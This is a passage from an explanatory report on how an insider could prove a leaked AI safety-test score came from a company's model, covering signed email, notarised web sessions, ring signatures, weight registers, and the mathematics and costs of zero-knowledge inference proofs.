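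In the rule's standard case, the certifying person compares a copy with an original they can examine. A salted commitment is slightly different, because an expert would have to explain the salt, and the commitment may be the only trace of the file as the employee saw it. The committee deliberately left room for other reliable methods of identification, so a court might well accept a salted commitment. This question would matter less if the company itself had produced the log, because the company would find it hard to deny that the log was its own.

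### Two published uses

In the best-known example of publishing hashes in advance, WikiLeaks posted three "pre-commitments" on Twitter on 16 October 2016, labelled "John Kerry", "Ecuador" and "UK FCO" (Britain's Foreign Office). Gizmodo (2016) reproduced the messages, each containing a 64-character code, the usual written length of a SHA-256 hash. Associated Press' *Mystery swirls around Assange's status at Ecuadorean Embassy* (2016) explained that such codes let people verify the integrity of material released later. It also quoted a security researcher who took the messages as a warning to the three named parties that WikiLeaks had damaging material in reserve.

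According to Snopes' *WikiLeaks' Julian Assange Isn't Dead, Just Offline* (2016), many readers mistook the codes for a sign that the organisation's founder had died and that a "dead man's switch" was about to release its secrets. The hashes also didn't show that their labels were accurate, since anyone can write "John Kerry" next to the hash of an unrelated file. An employee who published a hash like this would alert her employer and gain little credibility, so she would usually do better to lodge it privately.

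Anthropic provides a more orderly example. It uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software, and it publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, before it can safely release the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies a structured text file with sorted fields, no spaces between elements and a stated character encoding, hashed with SHA-3-512. Once the details are public, anyone can download the file, hash it and compare the result with the earlier entry. If Anthropic edits a finding, it adds a new entry with the new hash and keeps the old hash on the list, marked as withdrawn. The listed fields don't include a salt, but they include technical details, reproduction steps and the hash of a demonstration file, which together would presumably be too hard to guess.

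The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, but its dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic (2026) notes on the dashboard that the date shown for a commitment comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. A reader who wants to know when a commitment existed therefore has to trust Anthropic or find an old copy of the page. A token from an outside timestamping authority would settle when each commitment existed.

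## Showing that a record or model is the company's

A matching hash, a valid timestamp and a valid proof of a score of 62 are of little use to a regulator who can't connect the file or the weights to the company. The engineer could download a free model, train it to answer questions about pathogens, commit to its weights and produce a valid proof that it solves 62 of the 100 tasks. The company could also train a copy of its own model to refuse nearly everything, commit to that copy and produce a valid proof of a score of 5.

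### The need for an independent reference

In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) call the guarantee of such a proof "commitment-relative" because the proof ties an output to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. They show that a provider could announce a large model but commit to weights built around a much smaller one, for instance by making some layers pass their inputs through unchanged. The provider could then run only the small model, and every proof would still be valid. The proofs remain sound because the outputs do follow from the committed weights, but the verifier has nothing else to compare those weights with.

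FlashProve also relies on a trusted party to vouch for a model's identity. Ticong reported for eWeek in November 2026 that FlashProve's documentation requires customers to get the model's commitment from such a party. A customer who gets the commitment only from the service being tested cannot independently verify which model the proof is about.

The engineer has to link the company to the record showing 62, and the released model to the tested one. Most available tools help with the first link.

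### Signatures on models and logs

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. In simplified form, an RSA public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) that defines the function f(x) = xᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing xᵉ by n. Anyone can compute f, but only the holder of the private key can find an input that gives a chosen output. To sign a message, the holder finds the x for which f(x) equals the message's hash. Anyone else can check the signature by computing f(x) and comparing it with the hash.

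A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message. Connecting the key to the company takes separate evidence, usually a certificate from an organisation that checks identities. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that Sigstore's tool for signing models also accepts plain key pairs and self-signed certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate with the company's name on it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a stricter check, in which the user specifies both the expected identity and the service that vouches for it.

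Model signing is already in routine use. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle has adopted it too. According to Google (2025), signing is meant to let users confirm that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers made. That helps people who download models, but a company that never releases its weights has less reason to publish a signature for them, and a signature on the weights wouldn't authenticate a test log.

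Signed logs would be more useful to the engineer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that signs a record of how a model was trained, which anyone can check with the platform's public key. By contrast, it calls model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, "self-declared statements". If the company's test system signed each log as it wrote it, the engineer could prove in zero knowledge that she holds a log with a valid company signature and a line reporting 62. The signature would be evidence that the log came from the company, which a proof about the file's contents alone does not provide.

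Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint on proving the answers of commercial AI services, objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This objection matters much less for a whistleblower, because a company has hardly any motive to sign a record that damages it. Its signature on the 62 would therefore be strong evidence that the 62 came from the company. The company could still reply that the engineer, or someone else with access to the signing key, had signed a forgery.

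The company could also dispute whether the key was valid at the time. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), which deals with signed packages of AI software, states that its method for replacing old keys assumes an honest registry that publishes accurate dates for each key. A public log of keys that nobody can rewrite without detection would reduce this risk.

The main obstacle is that the engineer can't add a company signature after the fact, so the logs will have one only if the company's systems already sign them. Outsiders generally can't tell whether they do. Signatures on individual model answers appear to be even rarer. Sharif claims, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not adopted as a standard, that no production system signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a specific model version.

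### Email that the company has already signed

Most companies do automatically sign one kind of record, their outgoing email. Under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a mail server adds a signature to each message so that other servers can detect forged senders. The signature covers a hash of the message body, including attachments, and selected headers such as the sender and subject. The public key is in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of addresses. WikiLeaks used these signatures in 2016 to authenticate emails from the account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

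Suppose the test system emailed "62 of 100 tasks solved" to a list of managers that also included the engineer. If the message has a DKIM signature, she needs no further cooperation from anyone. She must keep the original message with all its headers, because forwarding it normally creates a new message with a new signature, which shows only that she sent it. But many servers sign only mail that leaves the organisation, so an internal message may have no signature.

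A zero-knowledge proof could let her keep the email to herself. The public part of the statement would be the company's DKIM key and the phrase "62 of 100 tasks solved", and the witness would be the complete message with its signature. She would prove that she holds a message that contains the phrase and passes the signature check, without revealing the recipients or the rest of the text. The computation consists only of hashing, one signature check and a text search. The open-source project ZK Email provides code for such proofs. These proofs are probably the most practical zero-knowledge proofs available to an employee today, although they concern an email rather than a model.

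The phrase could still mislead, because DKIM authenticates the company's mail domain, not the truth of the message. The server would have signed an email in which the engineer herself wrote "62 of 100 tasks solved". The proof should therefore also reveal that the sender was the automated test system, or at least that it wasn't her. Even a message from the test system could give a wrong score because of a grading error.

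Companies also replace their DKIM keys. Once a company removes an old public key from the directory, a recipient needs a reliable copy of that key to check emails signed with it. The engineer should save the key along with the email, ideally with independent evidence that it belonged to the company's domain on the date of the email. Some cryptographers recommend that mail providers publish their retired private keys, so that stolen emails can't be authenticated years later. Anyone could then forge a signature with the old key, so the engineer would need a timestamp to show that her signed email existed before the company published the key.

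### Notarised web sessions

The 62 may exist only on an internal web page. A screenshot is easy to fake, and so is a recording of the encrypted connection. In an ordinary secure web session, the server uses its certificate to prove its identity at the start. After that, the browser and the server protect their messages with the same shared keys, so a user who has those keys could make any page look as if the server had sent it.

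TLSNotary, an open-source tool, removes this ability by splitting the user's side of the keys between her and a second party, the notary. Their computers carry out the necessary calculations together, without either one holding the complete keys. The session then runs in three steps:

1. The user requests the page, and the server responds as it would to any browser.
2. She commits to the encrypted response before she learns enough to forge one, and the notary signs the commitment without seeing the page.
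3. She later opens the parts she wants to show and keeps the rest hidden.

The server doesn't have to change anything. DECO, a protocol that researchers at Cornell published in 2020, works similarly and lets the user prove a fact about the page, such as "the score is above 50", without showing the page. In both designs, a third party must take part during the session. If the notary were a friend of the engineer's, the two could combine their keys and forge a page, so the regulator would do best to act as the notary or choose one.

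A notarised session could show that a server with the company's certificate sent the internal page with the figure 62. It couldn't show that the figure was true, or even that it had been on the page for long. If the page were on an internal wiki, the engineer could have edited it a minute before the session, so a read-only results page would be better evidence.

Pages from internal tools are also the hardest to notarise. The engineer's computer has to reach both the internal server and an outside notary, and company networks often block connections like the one to the notary. Some internal servers use certificates that only the company's own machines recognise, so an outsider can't independently confirm the server's name. Capturing the session may itself breach company rules, because it involves running unapproved software on a work system to collect confidential data. Redacting most of the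 page limits what the recipient sees but doesn't change how the engineer obtained it, so she should take legal advice before capturing it.

The company's public chatbot is much easier to reach. Without access to the weights or a proof of inference, anyone could notarise a conversation in which it gives a dangerous answer. This would show that the company's service sent that answer to that question. A hundred notarised conversations could approximate the test. But the public service may have filters and hidden instructions that the test lacked, so a score of 31 on it wouldn't refute the record of 62. A score of 62 would be far more damaging to the company, if the user reported every attempt, not just the successful ones.

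### Public registers of weight commitments

None of this establishes that the tested model is the released one, but a public register could. When a company released a model, it would file a weight commitment with an independent body, which would publish the commitment with the model's name, version and date. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) illustrates the benefit with the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and then deploys its model. The commitment binds the company to one model, so customers can ask for proofs that it hasn't switched to another.

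For the engineer, a register might make a proof of inference unnecessary. A careful test system would include a hash of the weights in its log. If the register lists the same hash under the released model's name, the tested and released models are the same. The register would have to list a plain hash, because matching a commitment that includes a secret random value requires the company's help. Weights are far too large to guess, so a plain hash would hide them well enough.

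If the hash isn't on the register, the log may concern an earlier version of the model. A register that included earlier versions could show the regulator whether the model that scored 62 was the final version or one from weeks earlier. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, suggests that developers commit all checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) to at least one independent governing body.

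Settings also affect a score, so a register could cover some of them too. Song's proposed commitment includes the number format of the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word. Such an entry would let the regulator tell a different model from the same model with different settings. It wouldn't show that the model is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that a model's identity does not by itself establish that the model is trustworthy.

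A company could also register one model and serve another, so without further checks a register entry is only the company's own declaration. The audit scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines a published commitment with random checks. For each answer, the provider also commits to the numerical scores used to select the model's words, and an auditor can later demand evidence for a sample of requests. Storing those scores takes only about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word), even for the largest open-source models.

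Anyone can already compute and publish a reference hash for a model whose weights are public. For closed models, AI companies would have to publish a fingerprint of every model they release, and neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to adopt FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Help Net Security reports that a FlashProve commitment is 6.5 MB, so storage is not the obstacle. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it would be one to four years before anyone could use secure chips to verify that a company had trained, tested and deployed the same model.

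Companies have their own reason to want this, since verifiable inference would help them detect tampering by insiders, as the *AViD Workshop 2026* report observes. But the engineer can't create the reference herself. She depends on the company to lodge a commitment, either by choice or because a regulator requires it.

### Showing that the source is an insider

If the engineer can't authenticate the record, she may still be able to show that she works where such records exist. ASML's *identity verification and collective safety with psst* describes several prototypes for this that a Harvard group built with Psst, an organisation that supports whistleblowers. One uses TLSNotary to confirm that a person's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email address, without collecting the person's name. Another gives the employee a unique code disguised as a grocery list. She emails it from her work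 address, and a server checks the email's DKIM signature. Despite the disguise, the company's mail records would presumably still show who sent the email and where it went.

Ring signatures provide a more general method. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman's *How to Leak a Secret* (2001) describes a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would reveal his name, and an anonymous message could have come from anyone. Instead, he signs on behalf of a "ring" that includes every cabinet member. The journalist can confirm that one of them signed, but not which one. The others don't have to agree or even know, because the signer needs only their public keys.

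The method builds on the RSA function f, which anyone can compute forwards but only the key's owner can reverse. Suppose the engineer is the second member of a ring of three, whose functions are f₁, f₂ and f₃. She has to produce three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ that satisfy

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v, where yᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ).

Here v is a random starting value and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. E is a reversible scrambling function whose key is the hash of her message, so a signature for one message won't fit another. She proceeds as follows:

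1. She picks v, x₁ and x₃ at random and computes y₁ and y₃ from her colleagues' public keys.
2. She works forwards from the inner v and backwards from the outer one, which leaves exactly one possible value for y₂.
3. She uses her private key to find the x₂ for which f₂(x₂) = y₂.
4. She publishes the message, the three public keys, v and the three x values.

The recipient computes each yᵢ and checks the equation. Someone without any of the three private keys couldn't complete step 3. The finished signature doesn't show who carried out that step, because x₂ looks as random as x₁ and x₃, and either colleague could have produced the same numbers. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody can identify the signer in a ring of r people with probability above 1/r. Each extra member adds only a little computation, so rings of hundreds are practical.

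Any member of a ring can sign a false statement, so a signature from "someone on the test team" shows that the source was in a position to know about the 62, not that the 62 is correct. A recipient also shouldn't count each signature as a separate witness, because in the scheme of Rivest and colleagues nobody can tell whether two signatures from the same ring came from the same person. Three reports might all be the engineer's. Later "linkable" versions reveal when one member has signed twice.

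The ring also protects the engineer less than 1/r suggests. In a ring of three, each person is a one-in-three suspect, and the company can question all of them. If only six people in a ring of 200 employees saw the figure, the content of the report narrows the suspects to those six, and writing style or an unusual detail may narrow them further. A larger ring is also a weaker credential, because most of its members might know nothing about the test. The engineer can include only colleagues whose public keys the recipient can reliably link to them, which may rule out most of the company.

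She may also worry that the recipient will share the signature, since a journalist can print it and let every reader check it. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* describes a variant that convinces the recipient that some member of the ring is the source but does not let the recipient convince anyone else. That would suit a first conversation with a reporter, but not a regulator who needs evidence to show a court.

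## Building a zero-knowledge proof of a model's output

A proof of inference ties one answer to a weight commitment. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes in unusual detail the steps one system uses to build such a proof, from the model's arithmetic to the final check.

### The relation

The prover claims to know weights W that satisfy two conditions:

- W opens the public commitment C.
- F(W, x, r) = y.

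F is the program that runs the model, x is the prompt and y is the reply. The program usually chooses each word partly at random, and it generates the randomness from a number r, called the seed. The same seed, weights and prompt always give the same reply.

The recipient needs to look closely at x, r and y, because a valid proof can still mislead. The prompt has to be the full text the model received. If someone put hidden instructions before the question, the answer may reflect those instructions more than the model. Solberg requires the verifier to have the whole sequence, including any such instructions.

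A prover who could choose the seed freely could run the model a thousand times and prove only the most alarming answer. Sable derives the seed from a hash of the commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random number the client picks. An engineer's proof would be more convincing if the regulator picked that number. The engineer could still discard an answer she didn't like and ask for another number, so the regulator should count her requests.

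Solberg also includes the rule for where a reply ends. Without it, a prover could prove the first half of a reply and leave out the sentence in which the model refuses to continue.

### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still leaves 256. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

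The order of operations can change with the hardware, the software and the number of requests that a server handles together. Solberg points out that floating-point inference is then not an exact function of its inputs, so there is no definite function F to prove. The differences are usually tiny, but one can change which of two words with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different text.

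The usual remedy is to rewrite the model in integer arithmetic. A weight of 0.3 might become 77, in units of 1/256. Sable stores the weights in its matrices as integers from −127 to 127, adds up their products exactly, and rounds the total by a fixed rule. The proof covers only this integer version, so the company has to serve that version if it wants to prove what customers receive.

Converting a model to integer arithmetic limits what an engineer can prove from an old log. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from floating-point inference matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position. So an exact proof of a logged answer would usually fail even if the log were genuine, and she would have to generate a new answer with the integer version. Song claims to prove ordinary floating-point serving without this conversion, using a separate rule for the rounding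 in each operation. If that claim holds up, a proof could cover the answers users see.

### Committing to the weights and the record

The prover next commits to the integer weights. The commitment must prevent the prover from changing the weights afterward, as an ordinary hash would, and also let the verifier check claims about linear combinations of them in later steps. Sable and FlashProve both use a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial.

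For example, the two weights 3 and 5 define the line 3 + 5X, whose values at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the values become 3, 9, 15 and 21. Two different lines cross at most once, so any change to the weights alters at least three of the four values, and a verifier who checks a random position will probably detect the change. The prover puts the encoded values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root.

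She then runs the integer model and records every intermediate value. Each word depends only on the text before it, so she can get the scores behind every choice in one pass over the prompt and the finished reply, without generating the reply again word by word. For 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg estimates that the record contains about 600 billion numbers, or several terabytes. Sable keeps only the values that pass between layers and recomputes the rest when it needs them. The prover also commits to the record before she learns any of the verifier's questions.

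*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a separate proof for each layer of the model, so several machines can make the proofs at once. Each proof refers to commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Without this check, a prover could run every layer correctly on unrelated numbers.

### Freivalds' check

Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying tables of intermediate values by tables of weights, an operation called matrix multiplication. A verifier who repeated these multiplications would do nearly as much computation as the model did. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for checking a matrix product with far less computation.

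Suppose A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and the prover claims that their product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The verifier picks a random vector r (unrelated to the seed), in this case (1, 2), and computes:

1. Br = (5 + 2 × 6, 7 + 2 × 8) = (17, 23)
2. A(Br) = (17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)
3. Cr = (19 + 2 × 22, 43 + 2 × 50) = (63, 143)

The last two results agree, as they must if C is the product of A and B. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the two results no longer match. The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes about 134 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million.

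The prover must not know r in advance. If she knew it was (1, 2), she could replace the second row of C with (45, 49), because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. Almost any other r would expose this forgery. Proof systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If the verifier picks each entry of r at random from the p possible remainders, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

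### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' verifier still needs all three matrices, and in a language model B would contain the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three co-authors published in 1992, reduces what the verifier needs from A and B to one number each.

It starts by extending each matrix beyond its actual rows and columns. With the two rows of A numbered 0 and 1, row s is (1 − s) times row 0 plus s times row 1. "Row 2" of A is then −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6). By the same rule, "column 3" of B is −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10). The entry of C at row 2 and column 3 should be 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. Extending the correct C gives 100, but extending the version with 51 gives 106.

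The verifier picks the row and the column at random, so a false C will almost certainly give a false entry. To check the sum of 100 without seeing (5, 6) or (8, 10), the two parties proceed as follows:

1. The prover turns 5 and 6 into the line 5 + X, and 8 and 10 into the line 8 + 2X. She sends their product, g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random X, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
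4. The prover supplies the value of the extended A at row 2 and column 4, which is 9, and of the extended B at row 4 and column 3, which is 16. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

A prover who claimed 106 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 40 + 18X + 8X². This passes the second step, but at X = 4 it gives 240, while the true values multiply to 144. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of X, so checking at a random X nearly always reveals that the claim is false.

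Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 5,120 terms takes 13 rounds. Solberg gives the standard bound of nd/|𝔽| on the probability that a false sum survives, where n is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomials and |𝔽| is the number of values from which the verifier chooses. In Sable, the verifier chooses from about 2¹²⁴ values, so for 13 rounds with quadratic polynomials the bound is about one in 10³⁶.

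The prover still has to justify the 9 and the 16. The 16 comes from the weights, so she must show that it agrees with the weight commitment. The 9 comes from A, which contains the results of an earlier step, so it becomes the next claim to check. Sable works backwards through the model in this way until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier already has.

### Lookup tables

Some steps in a model involve more than multiplication and addition. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1 by replacing each score s with eˢ and dividing each result by their total. The exponential is awkward to express in whole-number arithmetic, so the prover looks up its values in a public table.

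Suppose the scores are 5, 4 and 2. The program subtracts each from the highest, which gives 0, 1 and 3. For each difference x, it looks up 1,024 × e⁻ˣ in a table, rounded to the nearest whole number, and gets 1,024, 377 and 51. These total 1,452, so the shares are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, each within 0.02 percentage points of the exact figure. NanoZK's tables for softmax and similar steps have 65,536 entries each. Wang handles division by having the prover supply the quotient and checking it by multiplication.

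A lookup argument lets the verifier check that every value the prover used was in the table, without inspecting hundreds of billions of lookups. In a common version called LogUp, the prover commits to a count of how often she used each table entry. The verifier then picks a random number Z and compares two sums. The first adds 1/(Z − a) for every value a that the prover used. The second adds m/(Z − v) for every table entry v, where m is the count for v.

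Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 2, 2 and 3. The counts are 0, 2 and 1, and with Z = 5 the sum over her values and the sum over the table are both 7/6. If she used 2, 2 and 4 instead, the sum over her values would be 5/3. If she had known Z in advance, she could have matched that sum with false counts of 0, 2 and 2. But at Z = 6 those counts give 7/6, while her values give 1. She therefore has to commit to the counts before the verifier picks Z. For a table of inputs and outputs, another random number combines each pair into a single value, so she can't pair a genuine input with the wrong output.

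Lookups can also prove that a number lies within a certain range, because the table can list the permitted numbers. To prove that the model chose the highest-scoring word, the prover subtracts every other word's score from the winner's and shows that no difference is negative. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) builds its system around lookups and applies them directly to the operations in ONNX, an open file format for sharing models.

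The recipient must get the tables, or a hash of them, from a source other than the prover. A prover who supplied her own table of exponentials could change what the model computes and still prove every step. Solberg proposes that a registry publish a hash of the tables and other constants alongside the weight commitment.

### The wrap-around problem

Sable's prime is p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433. Numbers below it fit in a single machine word, which makes the prover fast. But arithmetic modulo p wraps round, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The numbers inside a model can come close to p, since a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹. An equation can therefore hold modulo p even when it is false for ordinary whole numbers.

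Solberg gives an example from normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values according to the sum of their squares. The program first multiplies a small sum by a power of two to bring it into the range from 16,384 to 65,535. Suppose the sum is 130,050, which is too large to need this, but a cheating prover multiplies it by 2¹⁴ anyway. The result is 2,130,739,200, which equals p + 32,767, so modulo p it becomes 32,767, which is within the permitted range. The sum would then count as about 2 in the proof, and the rescaled values would be about 255 times too large.

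Sable prevents this with a range check that requires the sum to be below 65,536 whenever the program multiplies it, so the result stays below 2³⁰ and can't reach p. Every equation in the proof needs limits that rule out wrapping, and a designer can easily miss a limit. Before Solberg added one of these limits during Sable's development, a randomised search found false values that a cheating prover could have used.

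The lookup sums can wrap too. If a prover used the same false value a exactly p times, its total contribution would be p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the false values would not affect the comparison. Sable's largest proofs make more than 300p lookups, so Solberg divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

For a few inputs, an intermediate value may exceed its limit, which leaves the integer model with no defined output. An honest prover has to stop in that case, so a missing proof isn't always a sign of evasion.

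### Opening the commitments at random points

The sumcheck and lookup steps leave the verifier with claims about committed data, such as "the extended B is 16 at row 4 and column 3". The prover proves this claim by folding the four numbers in B twice. The first fold combines the columns using the 3 and gives (8, 10). The second combines those two numbers using the 4 and gives −3 × 8 + 4 × 10 = 16.

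The prover can fold the encoded version of B by a matching rule, which halves its length each time. She commits to shorter versions along the way, and the verifier asks for their values at random positions. The verifier uses the Merkle paths to check that she had already committed to these values, and a short calculation to check that the folds agree. The code spreads any change over many positions, so a false fold is hard to hide.

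Sable checks 153 positions. In Solberg's analysis, a cheat has at most about a 0.72 chance of passing each check, and about a 2⁻⁷³ chance of passing all 153. This part of the analysis combines existing theorems, and Solberg acknowledges that no published theorem covers the exact combination.

### Replacing the questions with hashes

So far the verifier has chosen all the random values. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover takes them from a hash instead. In the sumcheck example, she would hash the weight commitment, the prompt, the reply, the claimed sum of 100 and the coefficients 40, 18 and 2, and the result would determine X. If she switched to 40 + 18X + 8X², X would change too. Each later random value comes from a hash that also covers the messages she has sent since the previous value.

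A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 510,000 values of this kind. The verifier recomputes them all from the proof. The hash must include everything the next question is meant to test, because once the prover sees the question, she can still change anything that was left out of the hash.

Sable uses a proof of work to make private retries require more computation. Before the hash selects the 153 positions, the prover must find a number whose hash meets a condition that only about one in a billion numbers satisfy. An honest prover does this once, but a cheat must repeat it for every new attempt. By Solberg's measure, this lowers the cheat's chance of success per hash computed from about 2⁻⁷³ to about 2⁻¹⁰³.

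### Masking the secret values

These steps show that the reply is correct, but they don't yet make the proof zero-knowledge. In the small code with weights 3 and 5, anyone who saw the values 8 and 13 at X = 1 and X = 2 could draw the line through them and recover both weights.

Each Sable proof reveals 153 random groups of four values in every column of encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let someone reconstruct the model. A company that needs to keep its weights secret couldn't safely use Sable in its present form.

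Masking hides the weights by adding random terms. The prover could replace 3 + 5X with 3 + 5X + aX² + bX³, where a and b are secret random numbers, and use a longer code to match. The values at X = 1 and X = 2 would then reveal nothing about the weights, because any other pair of weights would give the same two values for some choice of a and b. A third opened value would narrow the possible weights.

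A fixed number of random terms therefore protects only a fixed number of openings. This is presumably why FlashProve's weight commitment, which does hide the weights, can be used only a limited number of times. Infobae puts the limit at about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to prepare the model again. Song claims to have a commitment with no such limit.

The sumcheck messages also need masks, because the coefficients 40, 18 and 2 depend on the weights. In a standard method, the prover commits to a random polynomial beforehand and runs the protocol on a mixture of that polynomial and the real one. The final values, 9 and 16, need similar protection.

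A proof can leak other information even when masks hide the numbers. FlashProve leaves the model's architecture visible, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time needed to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. An employee who handed over such a proof could disclose design details that the company considers secret.

### What the prover must hold

The prover needs the full weights and the prompt. FlashProve can stream the weights through one graphics card a layer at a time, but the machine still needs about 290 GB of main memory, according to Help Net Security. NanoZK can use a commitment to hide the prompt from an auditor, but Wang says it doesn't hide the prompt from the provider. An engineer who can only send prompts to the model can't make any of these proofs, even if she has saved the answer and knows exactly how she got it.

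A copy of the weights may not be enough either, because she can't open a hiding commitment without the company's secret random values. A commitment without secret values, such as Sable's, avoids that problem, but she would still need exactly the same integer version of the weights, because rounding a single weight differently gives a different commitment. Solberg's conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic, so running it on other hardware can change a few weights that fall exactly halfway between two integers. Using the company's own integer files would be safest.

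## What current inference proofs cost and cover

Proving that a language model produced a given answer takes far more computation than producing the answer. Until recently, the difference was so large that nobody could prove an answer from one of the largest models in a useful amount of time. By November 2026 a single graphics card could do it, but only for short texts and an integer version of the model.

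### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove an inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes, according to Solberg's review of earlier work. A later system, zkGPT, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, but that was for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core, or twelve and a half hours for a 300-token reply. That figure is hard to assess because the preprint describes no experimental set-up.

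*DeepProve*, an open-source system, covers every layer of a model, from the incoming text to the choice of the next token. Its developers say it works with GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. Gemma 3 and Llama 2 each come in several sizes, so the names alone don't show how large a model the system can handle.

The two largest demonstrations with published code are Sable and FlashProve. Sable proves inference for models of about 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the proof-system company StarkWare, proves inference for an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

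The increase from 13 billion to 400 billion overstates the progress in one respect, because Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its weights for each token. The prover works only with those weights, which Help Net Security puts at about 17 billion. By this measure, Maverick is not much larger than the models that zkLLM handled, and the bigger improvement is in speed. According to Anthropic's comparison, relayed by Infobae, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve needs about nine seconds at its measured rate. Hardware may account for some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 5,000.

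The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model. Outsiders can't confirm these results because the company hasn't published its code, and noze notes that the company labels the benchmarks as alpha results.

The table sets Solberg's measurements of Sable beside Anthropic's of FlashProve.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
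| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics card | One H100 graphics card and 24 processor cores |
| Proving speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second | About 110 tokens a second |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking time | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
| Tokens checked | The whole reply | One by default |
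| Random choice of words | Covered | Not covered |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

### The price of one answer

FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second by proving 24 requests together. A full batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes, which works out to 9.3 seconds per request, or less than one cent if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Proving a single request would probably cost more than a twenty-fourth of the batch, but still very little. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents at public prices.

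The prover must also commit to the weights in advance, which takes about 39 minutes for Maverick. Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is the limit of roughly 16 million requests that Anthropic quotes. A company that proved requests one at a time would use up the commitment much sooner.

The overhead is a much more serious problem for a company that wants to prove everything it serves. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100 graphics cards. Help Net Security reports a per-card overhead of about 72 times across all runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. To keep up, the company would need dozens of extra cards for every card that now processes prompts.

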